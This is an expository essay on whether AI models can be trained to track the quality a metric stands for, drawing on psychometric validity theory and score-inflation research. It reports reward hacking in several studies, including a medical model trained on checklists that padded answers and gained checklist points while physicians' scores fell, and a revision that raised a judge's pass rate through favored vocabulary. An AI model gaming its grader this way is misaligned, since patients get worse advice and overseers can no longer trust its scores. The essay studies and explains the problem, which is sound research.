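# Can a model be trained to track the construct behind a metric rather than the metric?

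## Metrics, constructs and how models are trained

Developers use metrics to train AI models and to decide which ones to release. A metric might be the share of programming tests a model passes or the points its answers earn on a checklist. Each metric stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Passing tests stands in for correct code, and a checklist of medical points stands in for good medical advice. Training pushes a model toward whatever raises its metric, so it matters a great deal whether the model ends up producing the quality itself or only the signs of it that the metric detects.

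Researchers who design educational and psychological tests have worked on the same problem for decades, and their vocabulary applies here. A construct is a quality that we want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical skill. An indicator is any observable result that people take as evidence about the construct, such as an exam mark, a teacher's opinion or a solved problem. The metric is the indicator, or combination of indicators, that somebody scores and rewards.

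### A model that answers medical questions

Suppose developers want a model that answers patients' questions. The construct is the quality of the advice, meaning whether the answer gets the decision right for this patient and whether the patient comes away knowing what to do. The developers can't measure that directly from the text, so they write a checklist.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of using checklists to train models on medical questions, describes one such list for a patient who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The checklist has 32 weighted items. Listing concrete urgent warning signs earns 10 points, not presenting a single diagnosis as certain earns 9, stating that the pains followed a car accident earns 8, and describing whiplash or neck strain earns 7. A second model reads the answer and marks each item as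 met or unmet. The score is the total weight of the met items divided by 233, the total weight of all the items.

Here each item is an indicator and the weighted sum is the metric. The warning signs count for 4.3% of the total and the whiplash for 3.0%, but for a patient who may be bleeding internally, the warning signs matter much more.

### Reinforcement learning and its graders

Reinforcement learning is training by score. The model in training is called the policy, because one can view it as a rule for choosing outputs, and whatever assigns the score is the grader. The score itself is the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the procedure for medical questions. They gathered about 20,000 prompts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each one. Training then repeats three steps:

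1. The policy, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, writes 16 different answers to the same question.
2. The grader, a cheaper OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, applies the checklist and gives each answer a reward.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the 16. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the above-average answers become more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

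In the version with explicit weights, the reward for an answer is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader marks the item as met and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Imagine a checklist with one item of each sort, for a parent whose child has a fever. An answer that explains when to go to hospital (essential) and does nothing else scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. An answer that leaves this out, but lists common causes (important) and recommends fluids (optional), also scores 0.5. The algorithm receives the same number in both cases and treats the answers alike. Whatever the checklist and its weights fail to register about the quality of the advice has no way of reaching the policy.

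For computer code, the usual grader is a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. These checks are easy to run and leave little room for dispute, though a test suite covers only some of what a program has to do. Medicine mostly lacks comparable graders. As *ConRub-Med* (2026) points out, an open-ended medical answer may be partly correct, be incomplete, or contain an error with clinical consequences, and no automatic check can easily tell these cases apart.

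An older solution is the learned reward model. People pick the better of two answers, and developers train a separate model to predict their choices. In the standard formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their rewards. The trained model can then assign a reward to any answer, including answers no person has read. However, such models tend to rely on surface features, like length and formatting, that happened to correlate with people's choices.

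Checklists are partly a response to that, since anyone can read what they ask for. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with them improved results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, by up to 31% in relative terms over training on another model's bare rating from 1 to 10. A year later, some of the same researchers showed two separate ways a checklist can go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain that the grader can misapply the checklist, or the checklist can leave out things that matter. As a grader, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 17% of medical items, more often by being too generous than too strict. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls an extreme form of this "vacuous credit", in which the grader awards high marks on an item although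 the required information is nowhere in the answer.

People can also grade answers themselves, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. A doctor's approval is excellent evidence that medical advice is good, but it is still an indicator of the advice's quality.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reward hacking

The worry about rewarding an indicator is much older than language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The version most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

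The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar conclusion, which he formulated as early as 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." The second clause goes beyond Goodhart's law by including harm to the process itself. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Where superiors judged the police by this rate, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This made the statistic worthless and also made justice worse. Campbell also had school tests in mind, and education researchers later used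 the term "score inflation" for scores that rise more than the improvement in learning warrants.

Campbell's police officers and burglars knew what they were doing, but training can exploit a metric without such knowledge. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an optimizer can concentrate on a grader's mistakes without representing them, because it retains whatever scores well. The result is reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the grader's designers did not intend. The term describes how a model gets its score and does not imply a motive. To say that a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its behavior according to what it believes its grader rewards, is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

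*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a 4-billion-parameter medical model trained on weighted checklists. Across HealthBench, the model's score on detailed checklists like the ones used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For example, the trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that message. One criterion was that any emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

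In both cases another model, not a clinician, applied the criteria, and the size of the fall in the physicians' score depends on which model is used. The score fell by 28 points with the main judge, but by only 8 with a judge from the same family as the training grader. With both judges, however, the checklist score rose while the physicians' score fell.

The researchers could also see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

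Reward hacking can raise a metric without making anything worse. Wahi describes a revision to a model's instructions that adopted vocabulary favored by an automated judge. This raised the model's pass rate with the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of how quality changes as training pushes harder on an imperfect metric. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced the humans with a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy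 and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

They applied the pressure through reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling changes no parameters. Instead, the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

To describe the shape, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point. Their distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how differently two policies spread their probability over possible answers. The gold score then followed

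$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at up to 60,000, so for that method it was a real prediction. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores.

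Ordinary measurement noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow the normal distribution, then the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy:

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

When quality and the metric's error have equal variances, half of every apparent improvement is real. The metric overstates the gain, but quality never goes down. Quality peaks and then declines only if the errors grow or change in kind as the policy moves to where the metric is unreliable.

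The gold reward was also a model, so strictly speaking the experiment shows one model's score diverging from another's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the divergence from the starting policy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%.

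Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) gave a proof-based account of the curve in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied small, fully specified decision problems, in which every possible policy can be drawn as a point in a solid with flat faces. Each point records how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and any reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, training improves both at first. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid and has to move along it. The part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face may point away from the true reward, and if it does, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. This drop occurred in 19.3% of their experiments, and the researchers derived a stopping rule that provably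 avoids it.

So the curve is common but far from universal. A metric that adds the same constant to every answer's true quality gives every answer the wrong score, but it is safe to optimize because it ranks them all correctly. Wahi lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. The medical model looks more like immediate decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a retraining run in which the model's score on the physicians' criteria had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first saved copy, at step 50 of 300, and ended at 23.8, so if there was a peak, it came very early.

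### Where construct and metric disagree

On most questions, a good medical answer also scores well on a sensible checklist. A high score on those questions therefore doesn't show whether a model tracks the construct (the quality of the answer) or the metric (the checklist score). The two kinds of model behave differently only when the best answer isn't the highest-scoring one, as when a frightened parent needs a short, clear instruction but the checklist rewards length.

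Can training produce a model that tracks the construct in those cases, and how would anyone know? A construct by definition cannot be observed directly, so every check on the metric, from the gold reward model to the physicians' criteria, is another indicator.

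## What it takes for a score to measure a construct

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what research a test needed before publication. The usual method was to compare the test with a criterion, an accepted measure of the same thing. For example, to check whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation, a researcher can give both to the same pupils and see whether the results correlate. But many personality traits had no accepted measure, so the committee introduced the term construct validity. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the theory behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

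### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no interpretation, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, and a critic can reply that it really measures academic ambition. They then imagine further findings that would make the anxiety claim convincing. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety score higher than other patients. The correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

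A theory of anxiety, however rough, connects these findings. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, an "interlocking system of laws" that relate observations to each other, constructs to observations, and constructs to other constructs. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the laws must involve things people can observe. Two different procedures measure the same construct if the network links both to it. For example, physicists use the same concept of temperature for the sun and for a gas in the laboratory, although they measure the two in entirely different ways.

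By this standard, one good correlation isn't enough to show that a grader measures the quality of medical advice. Developers would have to say what else should be true if it did, and then check. For instance, answers by experienced doctors should outscore answers by students, and padding an answer without adding information should not change its score.

The criterion used to check a test isn't automatically a better measure of the construct than the test is. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates patients for "compulsive rigidity" so that researchers can check a test based on counting dots in a drawing. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. Counting the dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening the blotter, so a disagreement between the rating and the test doesn't by itself show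 that the test is wrong. Likewise, the physicians' criteria that exposed the medical model's decline are probably better evidence of quality than the training checklist, but that judgment about two indicators needs its own support.

A new indicator can replace the one first used to justify it. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch, and the kinetic theory of heat explained why. In the same way, a learned grader could in principle become a better measure than the human ratings it started from. It would first need a similar body of confirmed predictions, and high agreement with the raters is only the start of one.

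When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. A developer whose model improves on the checklist but gets worse on the physicians' criteria could conclude that the checklist is a poor measure, or that the physicians were judging something other than quality. The second conclusion redefines the construct. Cronbach and Meehl allow this if the researcher tests the new version on fresh data. They warn that a test developer who privately thinks "so much the worse for the theory" risks "delusion" unless the research continues with a better theory.

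One of their checks applies to training. If special instruction raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test, researchers should check whether the pupils also do better in school. If they do, the gain counts in the test's favor. If they have only become better at taking tests, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training against a grader is very intense instruction aimed at a score, so a grader that looks valid on ordinary answers can still fail this check.

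Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could express construct validity, but they showed how data can put limits on it. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a test meant to measure it correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable differences in scores. Most measures lack even limits this wide. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many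 popular measures is unknown.

### Separating the trait from the method

Agreement between two indicators is weak evidence that they measure the intended construct if both have the same errors. Donald Campbell worked on this problem well before he formulated Campbell's law. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait, the construct it is supposed to measure, and a method, such as a questionnaire or a rating by friends. Both affect the score. To separate their effects, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

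The following matrix is invented. A model judge and a panel of physicians each rate the same medical answers for factual correctness and for completeness. Each figure in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between two rounds of the same rating by the same method.

| | Judge: correctness | Judge: completeness | Physicians: correctness | Physicians: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correctness** | (0.85) | | | |
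| **Judge: completeness** | 0.63 | (0.85) | | |
| **Physicians: correctness** | 0.48 | 0.19 | (0.73) | |
| **Physicians: completeness** | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 | (0.73) |

Campbell and Fiske first require that different methods of measuring the same trait give correlated results. Here the judge's and physicians' scores have a respectable correlation of 0.48 on both correctness and completeness. This correlation should also exceed the one between different traits measured by different methods, and it does, since that one is only 0.19.

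The trouble appears when we compare 0.48 with the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The physicians pass, because their two ratings correlate 0.35. The judge fails, because its two ratings correlate 0.63. The judge's score for correctness has more in common with its own score for completeness than with the physicians' opinion of correctness. (Campbell and Fiske also ask that the traits show the same pattern of relationships whichever method is used, but a test of that needs at least three traits.)

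Most of the 0.63 correlation between the judge's ratings of correctness and completeness must come from the judge, because the correlation drops to 0.19 when the judge rates one trait and the physicians rate the other. If the only cause were that correct answers tend to be complete, the correlation would be just as strong in both cases.

With a few assumptions we can say how much. Let each score be the sum of the trait, a general impression peculiar to the method, and random noise. The two traits have a correlation of $\rho$, and everything else is independent. If $t_J^2$ and $m_J^2$ are the shares of the judge's variance that come from the trait and from the general impression, and $t_P^2$ is the physicians' trait share, then

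$$t_J t_P = 0.48, \qquad \rho\, t_J t_P = 0.19, \qquad \rho\, t_J^2 + m_J^2 = 0.63, \qquad t_J^2 + m_J^2 = 0.85.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $\rho \approx 0.40$. Subtracting the third from the fourth gives $(1-\rho)\,t_J^2 = 0.22$, so $t_J^2 \approx 0.37$ and $m_J^2 \approx 0.48$. So 37% of the variation in the judge's scores reflects the trait it is rating, and 48% reflects its general impression of the answer. The same calculation for the physicians gives 63% and 10%.

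The judge is also more reliable than the other measure, at 0.85 against 0.73, so developers who checked only whether their grader gives consistent marks would prefer the worse measure. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible.

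Suppose developers use the judge's correctness score as the reward. A policy can raise that score by getting more facts right, or by producing whatever gives this judge a good general impression, perhaps fluent prose and medical vocabulary. Asking the judge about ten traits instead of two would not prevent the policy from raising its score the second way, because the same impression would affect all ten scores.

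Real data have often looked like this. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Another study measured people's attitudes toward their fathers and their bosses. The two attitudes correlated 0.64 when both were measured by interview, but the interview measure of attitude toward the boss correlated −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude. The 0.64 correlation by itself would have seemed to confirm that people have a general attitude toward authority.

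This approach depends on methods that are really different. If two graders share a bias, every correlation between them goes up, including the one that is supposed to show validity. Shared bias is one possible reason the medical model's measured decline on the physicians' criteria was much smaller when the judge came from the same family as the training grader. A matrix built from two closely related language models could look excellent and provide very little information about medicine.

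### What a score leaves out and what it lets in

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), divides the ways a score can go wrong into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct makes scores differ. In Messick's view, every assessment has both problems, and the principles apply to measures of objects and institutions as well as people.

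Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard or too easy for some people. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. A musician who happens to have practiced the piece set for a sight-reading test gets a higher mark than their sight-reading deserves. A candidate who spots a clue in the format of an exam question also gets a higher mark than their knowledge deserves.

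Graders of AI output have the same faults. A test suite for a sorting program underrepresents correctness if it never tries an empty list. A program that checks mathematical answers makes the task irrelevantly hard if it rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected format. Vacuous credit, where a grader awards marks for information that isn't in the answer, is an extreme case of irrelevant easiness. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) gives a subtler example. A model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A grader that looks for expressions of humility would give it credit anyway.

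Suppose an answer's quality is $A + B$ and its score is $A + N$. The score omits $B$, the underrepresented part of the construct, and includes $N$, which is irrelevant to the construct. Training on the score doesn't reward the policy for improving $B$, and it rewards a point of $N$ as much as a point of $A$. If $N$ is easier to produce than $A$, the score can rise while $A$ stays the same and $B$ declines.

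Some irrelevant variance that would make an exam unfair is harmless in training. Suppose a grader marks every answer about children too harshly. This makes it unfair to compare a model tested on pediatric questions with one tested on questions about adults. But the training procedure described earlier compares 16 answers to the same question, so a penalty that lowers all their scores equally cancels out. A training target needs to be free of the irrelevant influences that the policy can change by writing a different answer.

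Messick calls the question of which influences are irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But it is relevant in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that includes communication and for which the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics set standards. Length poses the same problem in medical advice. If the construct is the accuracy of the information, a 10,000-character answer is no worse for being long. If the construct includes whether a frightened parent knows what to do after reading the answer, the grader ought to take length into account.

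### From a score to a decision

For Messick, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, and not to the test itself. The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed this idea into a procedure, most fully in Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. According to *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the procedure, researchers first write down the claims that lead from an observation to a decision and then test the assumptions behind them. Kane distinguishes four inferences, which for a medical grader would run as follows:

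1. **Scoring** turns an answer into a number. The grader has to apply the checklist correctly, and GPT-4o-mini's disagreements with stronger models are evidence against this inference.
2. **Generalization** goes from the score to performance in the test setting as a whole. Another sample of similar questions, with checklists written in the same way, should give much the same result.
3. **Extrapolation** goes from the test setting to the real world. Real patients leave out important facts, ask follow-up questions and misunderstand what they read.
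4. **Implications** lead from real-world performance to a decision, such as releasing the model.

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, a grader may apply its checklist without scoring errors even though the checklist omits what patients most need.

The last inference matters most for training, because using a score as a reward is different from reporting it. Developers might have good evidence that a checklist correctly ranks finished models that never trained on it. To use the same checklist as a reward, they must also assume that the score will still reflect quality after a policy has adapted to it, and evidence gathered before training can't establish that.

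### The attribute as a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that validity theory had become too complicated and had lost sight of the main point. By their definition, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

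The argument for this view is that a score can easily correlate with a construct without measuring it. If better medical answers are usually longer, word count correlates with quality. It may also fit into a network of other findings, for instance if experienced doctors write more. But word count doesn't measure quality, because correcting a dangerous error can improve an answer without changing its length. Defining quality as whatever the checklist scores would be no better, because every checklist would then measure its own construct perfectly.

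The editing experiment on the medical checklist comes close to the research that Borsboom and colleagues recommend. Deleting an answer's key recommendation seriously reduces its quality, yet it changed the reward only about as much as a harmless paraphrase did. The checklist's score barely responded to one of the most important parts of the construct, however well it might correlate with other measures. Researchers can edit an answer and rescore it, but psychologists can rarely test a measure so directly, since they can't remove a pupil's understanding of fractions and give the test again.

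The causal definition is too weak a standard for training targets, though. It requires the attribute to affect the score but allows other things to affect it too. If correctness produces the 37% in the invented matrix, the model judge is a valid measure of correctness by this definition, but a policy can still exploit the 48% that comes from the judge's general impression. A safe target has to meet the causal condition and also exclude the irrelevant influences that Messick describes.

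### A formal definition for AI experiments

A recent definition from machine learning is also causal. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, are concerned with experiments that would cost too much to run in full, so that researchers replace some part of them with a cheaper substitute. They write $\psi$ for a training recipe, $a$ for a change to it and $y$ for the outcome of interest. The effect of the change is the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it:

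$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi].$$

A substitute outcome $y'$ is construct-valid if it shows the same effect as the original:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y'; \psi).$$

The definition concerns changes, so a substitute that is always ten points too high still meets it. The definition also applies to each change separately. A checklist might correctly show the benefit of adding medical textbooks to the training data but be useless for showing the effect of training on the checklist itself.

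The medical model illustrates the second case. Let $a$ be the checklist training, $y$ the score on the physicians' criteria and $y'$ the checklist score. With both judges, training lowered $y$ and raised $y'$, so rescaling the scores could not make the effects agree. The definition is stricter than developers need in one respect. A substitute that always showed twice the true effect would fail it, even though developers using that substitute would always choose correctly between recipes.

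König and colleagues apply the same idea to substitute treatments. To estimate how much private information a model leaks, researchers often take a finished model and train it further on the sensitive documents, repeating them several times. In the main training run, a model typically sees each document once and soon forgets the early ones. The substitute experiment therefore measures the effect of a different treatment and tends to overestimate the leak.

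All of this assumes that the original outcome $y$ measures the construct. König and colleagues explicitly set aside whether it does, for example whether a score on MMLU, a widely used AI benchmark, reflects general reasoning ability. They refer readers to other work on that question, including a 2025 paper in which Hanna Wallach and colleagues call the evaluation of generative AI "a social science measurement challenge". The definition König and colleagues give can show that a checklist and a panel of physicians disagree about the effect of training, but not that the physicians are right.

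### Discovery or decision

The theories differ most over what, if anything, makes a measure right. If a construct is a real cause of the scores, as Borsboom and colleagues require, it exists apart from the indicators, and they could all agree and still be wrong. For example, a sorting program that fails on some lists is incorrect even if its test suite, a reviewer and a second model all approve it.

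Other constructs depend partly on what people choose to include. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists who study aggressiveness. One counts only open attacks on other people, and the other also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. More data can't settle this, because they don't disagree about the data. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network.

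The quality of medical advice depends partly on facts and partly on value judgments. Whether the patient is bleeding internally is a fact, and so is whether the answer mentions the warning signs. But better measurement could not determine how many unnecessary hospital trips are acceptable to catch one emergency in time, or how much thoroughness to give up to reduce the risk that a worried parent stops reading. Gunjal and colleagues had to make a choice of this kind when they decided how much more an essential item should count than an optional one.

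Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Messick keeps them together, and counts the unintended consequences of using a score as evidence about its meaning. Suppose a grader tracks quality well only until developers train on it. Messick would count this against the validity of the score, whereas under Cizek's division the original interpretation could have been sound and the use indefensible. The developers should stop rewarding the score in either case, but Cizek's division is more practical for them because it separates questions that evidence about the score's meaning can answer from decisions about its use that somebody has to justify.

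For training, it makes sense to divide the construct itself in the same way. Factual correctness fits the causal account well. Overall quality is better understood as several real attributes combined according to a decision about how to weigh them. On a strict reading of Borsboom and colleagues, that combination may not be an attribute, in which case only its components can be validly measured. If a model departs from its metric on a matter of fact, better evidence can show which was wrong. A disagreement about how to weigh one good against another can be settled only by what the people responsible have decided, and if they haven't decided, the model has no construct to track. They also have to decide before they see the results, because otherwise they can redefine the construct to fit whatever the model does well.

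## How a score can rise without the learning it stands for

Even when everyone agrees on the construct and a test measures it well at first, efforts to raise the score can spoil the measurement. In *Measuring Up*, the testing researcher Daniel Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine publisher who wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. The typical adolescent knows far too many words to test them all, so the publisher chooses 40 of suitable difficulty, such as "feckless" and "disparage". The results show reasonably well which applicants have larger vocabularies. But if someone teaches all the applicants those 40 words on their way to the test, most of them get high scores, and those who paid attention to the lesson beat others who know more words.

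The test has no flaw, and the applicants do know its 40 words, but this is no longer evidence that they know thousands of others.

### Test weights and inference weights

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton developed a general account of such cases in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001), and Koretz and Béguin restated it in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010). Both papers treat a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately vague term for every aspect of performance that affects the score or matters to the conclusion people draw from it. Examples include finding the slope of a line and familiarity with multiple-choice questions.

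An element's effective test weight is the sensitivity of the score to performance on that element. If $\zeta$ is the score and $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ are a pupil's levels of performance on the elements, then

$$\zeta = f(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}.$$

For example, if a one-point improvement in a pupil's mastery of fractions raises the score by a quarter of a point when nothing else changes, fractions have a test weight of 0.25. The test's designers may not have planned that weight. Koretz and Béguin mention a test that gave coordinate geometry far more weight than the state's standards justified, because the algebra questions often used it incidentally.

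An element's inference weight is its importance to the construct. Designers usually leave these weights vague, and Koretz and Béguin doubt that anyone can readily formalize them. Still, comparing the two weights sorts the elements into three groups:

- **Tested elements** affect the score and matter to the construct, though the two weights may differ.
- **Implicit elements** matter to the construct, but the test omits them. For a broad subject this group is always very large. Even a test that covers every official standard omits most of what pupils should be able to do, because each standard can come up in so many forms.
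- **Irrelevant elements** affect the score but have an inference weight of zero.

Messick calls implicit elements construct underrepresentation, and irrelevant elements produce construct-irrelevant variance. The framework adds an account of what happens to the three groups when people try to raise the score.

### Why a small sample works when little depends on it

Pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the others. Suppose a course has ten equally important topics, and pupils' mastery of any two correlates at 0.6. Then a pupil's average on any four topics correlates at about 0.96 with the average on all ten. Leaving six topics out of a test adds some measurement error but does little other harm.

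That calculation holds only if nobody treats the four topics differently from the rest. If teachers know which topics the test covers, they can raise performance on those alone, and a gain on the tested topics no longer predicts a gain on the others. In 1951, E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardized achievement testing, warned that widespread use of a test would weaken its correlation with the real goals of teaching, because the behavior the test measured would itself become "the real objective of instruction".

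The damage can be hard to see in a correlation, however. If teachers add 20 points to every pupil's mastery of the four tested topics and nothing to the other six, the correlation across pupils between the test and a fuller one stays at 0.96, even though the test now greatly exaggerates how much pupils have learned. The correlation falls only if some classes respond more than others. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that inflation does vary systematically with the characteristics of pupils and schools.

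### Reallocation

Teachers can raise test scores without inflating them by spending more time teaching, working harder or finding better methods, and the resulting gains should appear on other tests and outside school too. At the other extreme, some cheat. Reallocation and coaching fall between these extremes and can produce real learning, inflation or both.

Reallocation means moving effort to match the content of the test. Some of it is desirable. If a test shows that ninth-graders are bad at solving equations, their teachers should probably spend more time on equations. Whether the score becomes inflated depends on what gets less time as a result. The mathematics score becomes misleading if the time comes from an untested part of mathematics that matters to the construct. Taking the time from history may be bad for the pupils, but it doesn't have that effect on the score.

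The usual American safeguard is alignment, which means matching tests and teaching to a state's published standards. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that this is not enough. For example, one of New York's old eighth-grade algebra standards covered the angles formed when a line crosses two parallel lines. Another said that pupils should understand that numerical information can take arithmetic, algebraic or graphical form. The state published nothing about their relative importance, but in four years it tested the first standard six times and never tested the second. A teacher who studied past tests would have known to skip the second standard.

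The construct is also broader than any state's list of standards. Koretz points out that an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington may hire people who went to school in Virginia, Maryland or the District of Columbia. The employer won't expect them to know different mathematics just because their schools followed different standards.

The earlier example of ten equally important topics shows how reallocation inflates a score. Pupils start with 50% mastery of each topic, the test covers four, and teachers move time from the other six to those four.

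| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery of each tested topic | 50% | 70% |
| Mastery of each untested topic | 50% | 45% |
| Test score | 50 | 70 |
| Average mastery of all ten topics | 50 | 55 |

The score has gained 20 points and the construct 5, so inflation is 15 points. If we are willing to put numbers on the inference weights and call them $w_i$, we can see where the 15 points come from. For a score that simply adds up the weighted elements,

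$$\text{inflation} = \sum_i (\lambda_i - w_i)\,\Delta\pi_i,$$

where $\Delta\pi_i$ is the change in mastery of topic $i$. Each tested topic has a test weight of 0.25 but an inference weight of only 0.10, and it improved by 20 points, so the four together contribute $4 \times 0.15 \times 20 = 12$ points. Each untested topic has a test weight of 0 and an inference weight of 0.10, and it lost 5 points, so the six contribute $6 \times (-0.10) \times (-5) = 3$. Most of the inflation would therefore exist even if the untested topics had not declined at all. If they had fallen to 36%, pupils would have known slightly less mathematics than before, and the score would still have risen by 20.

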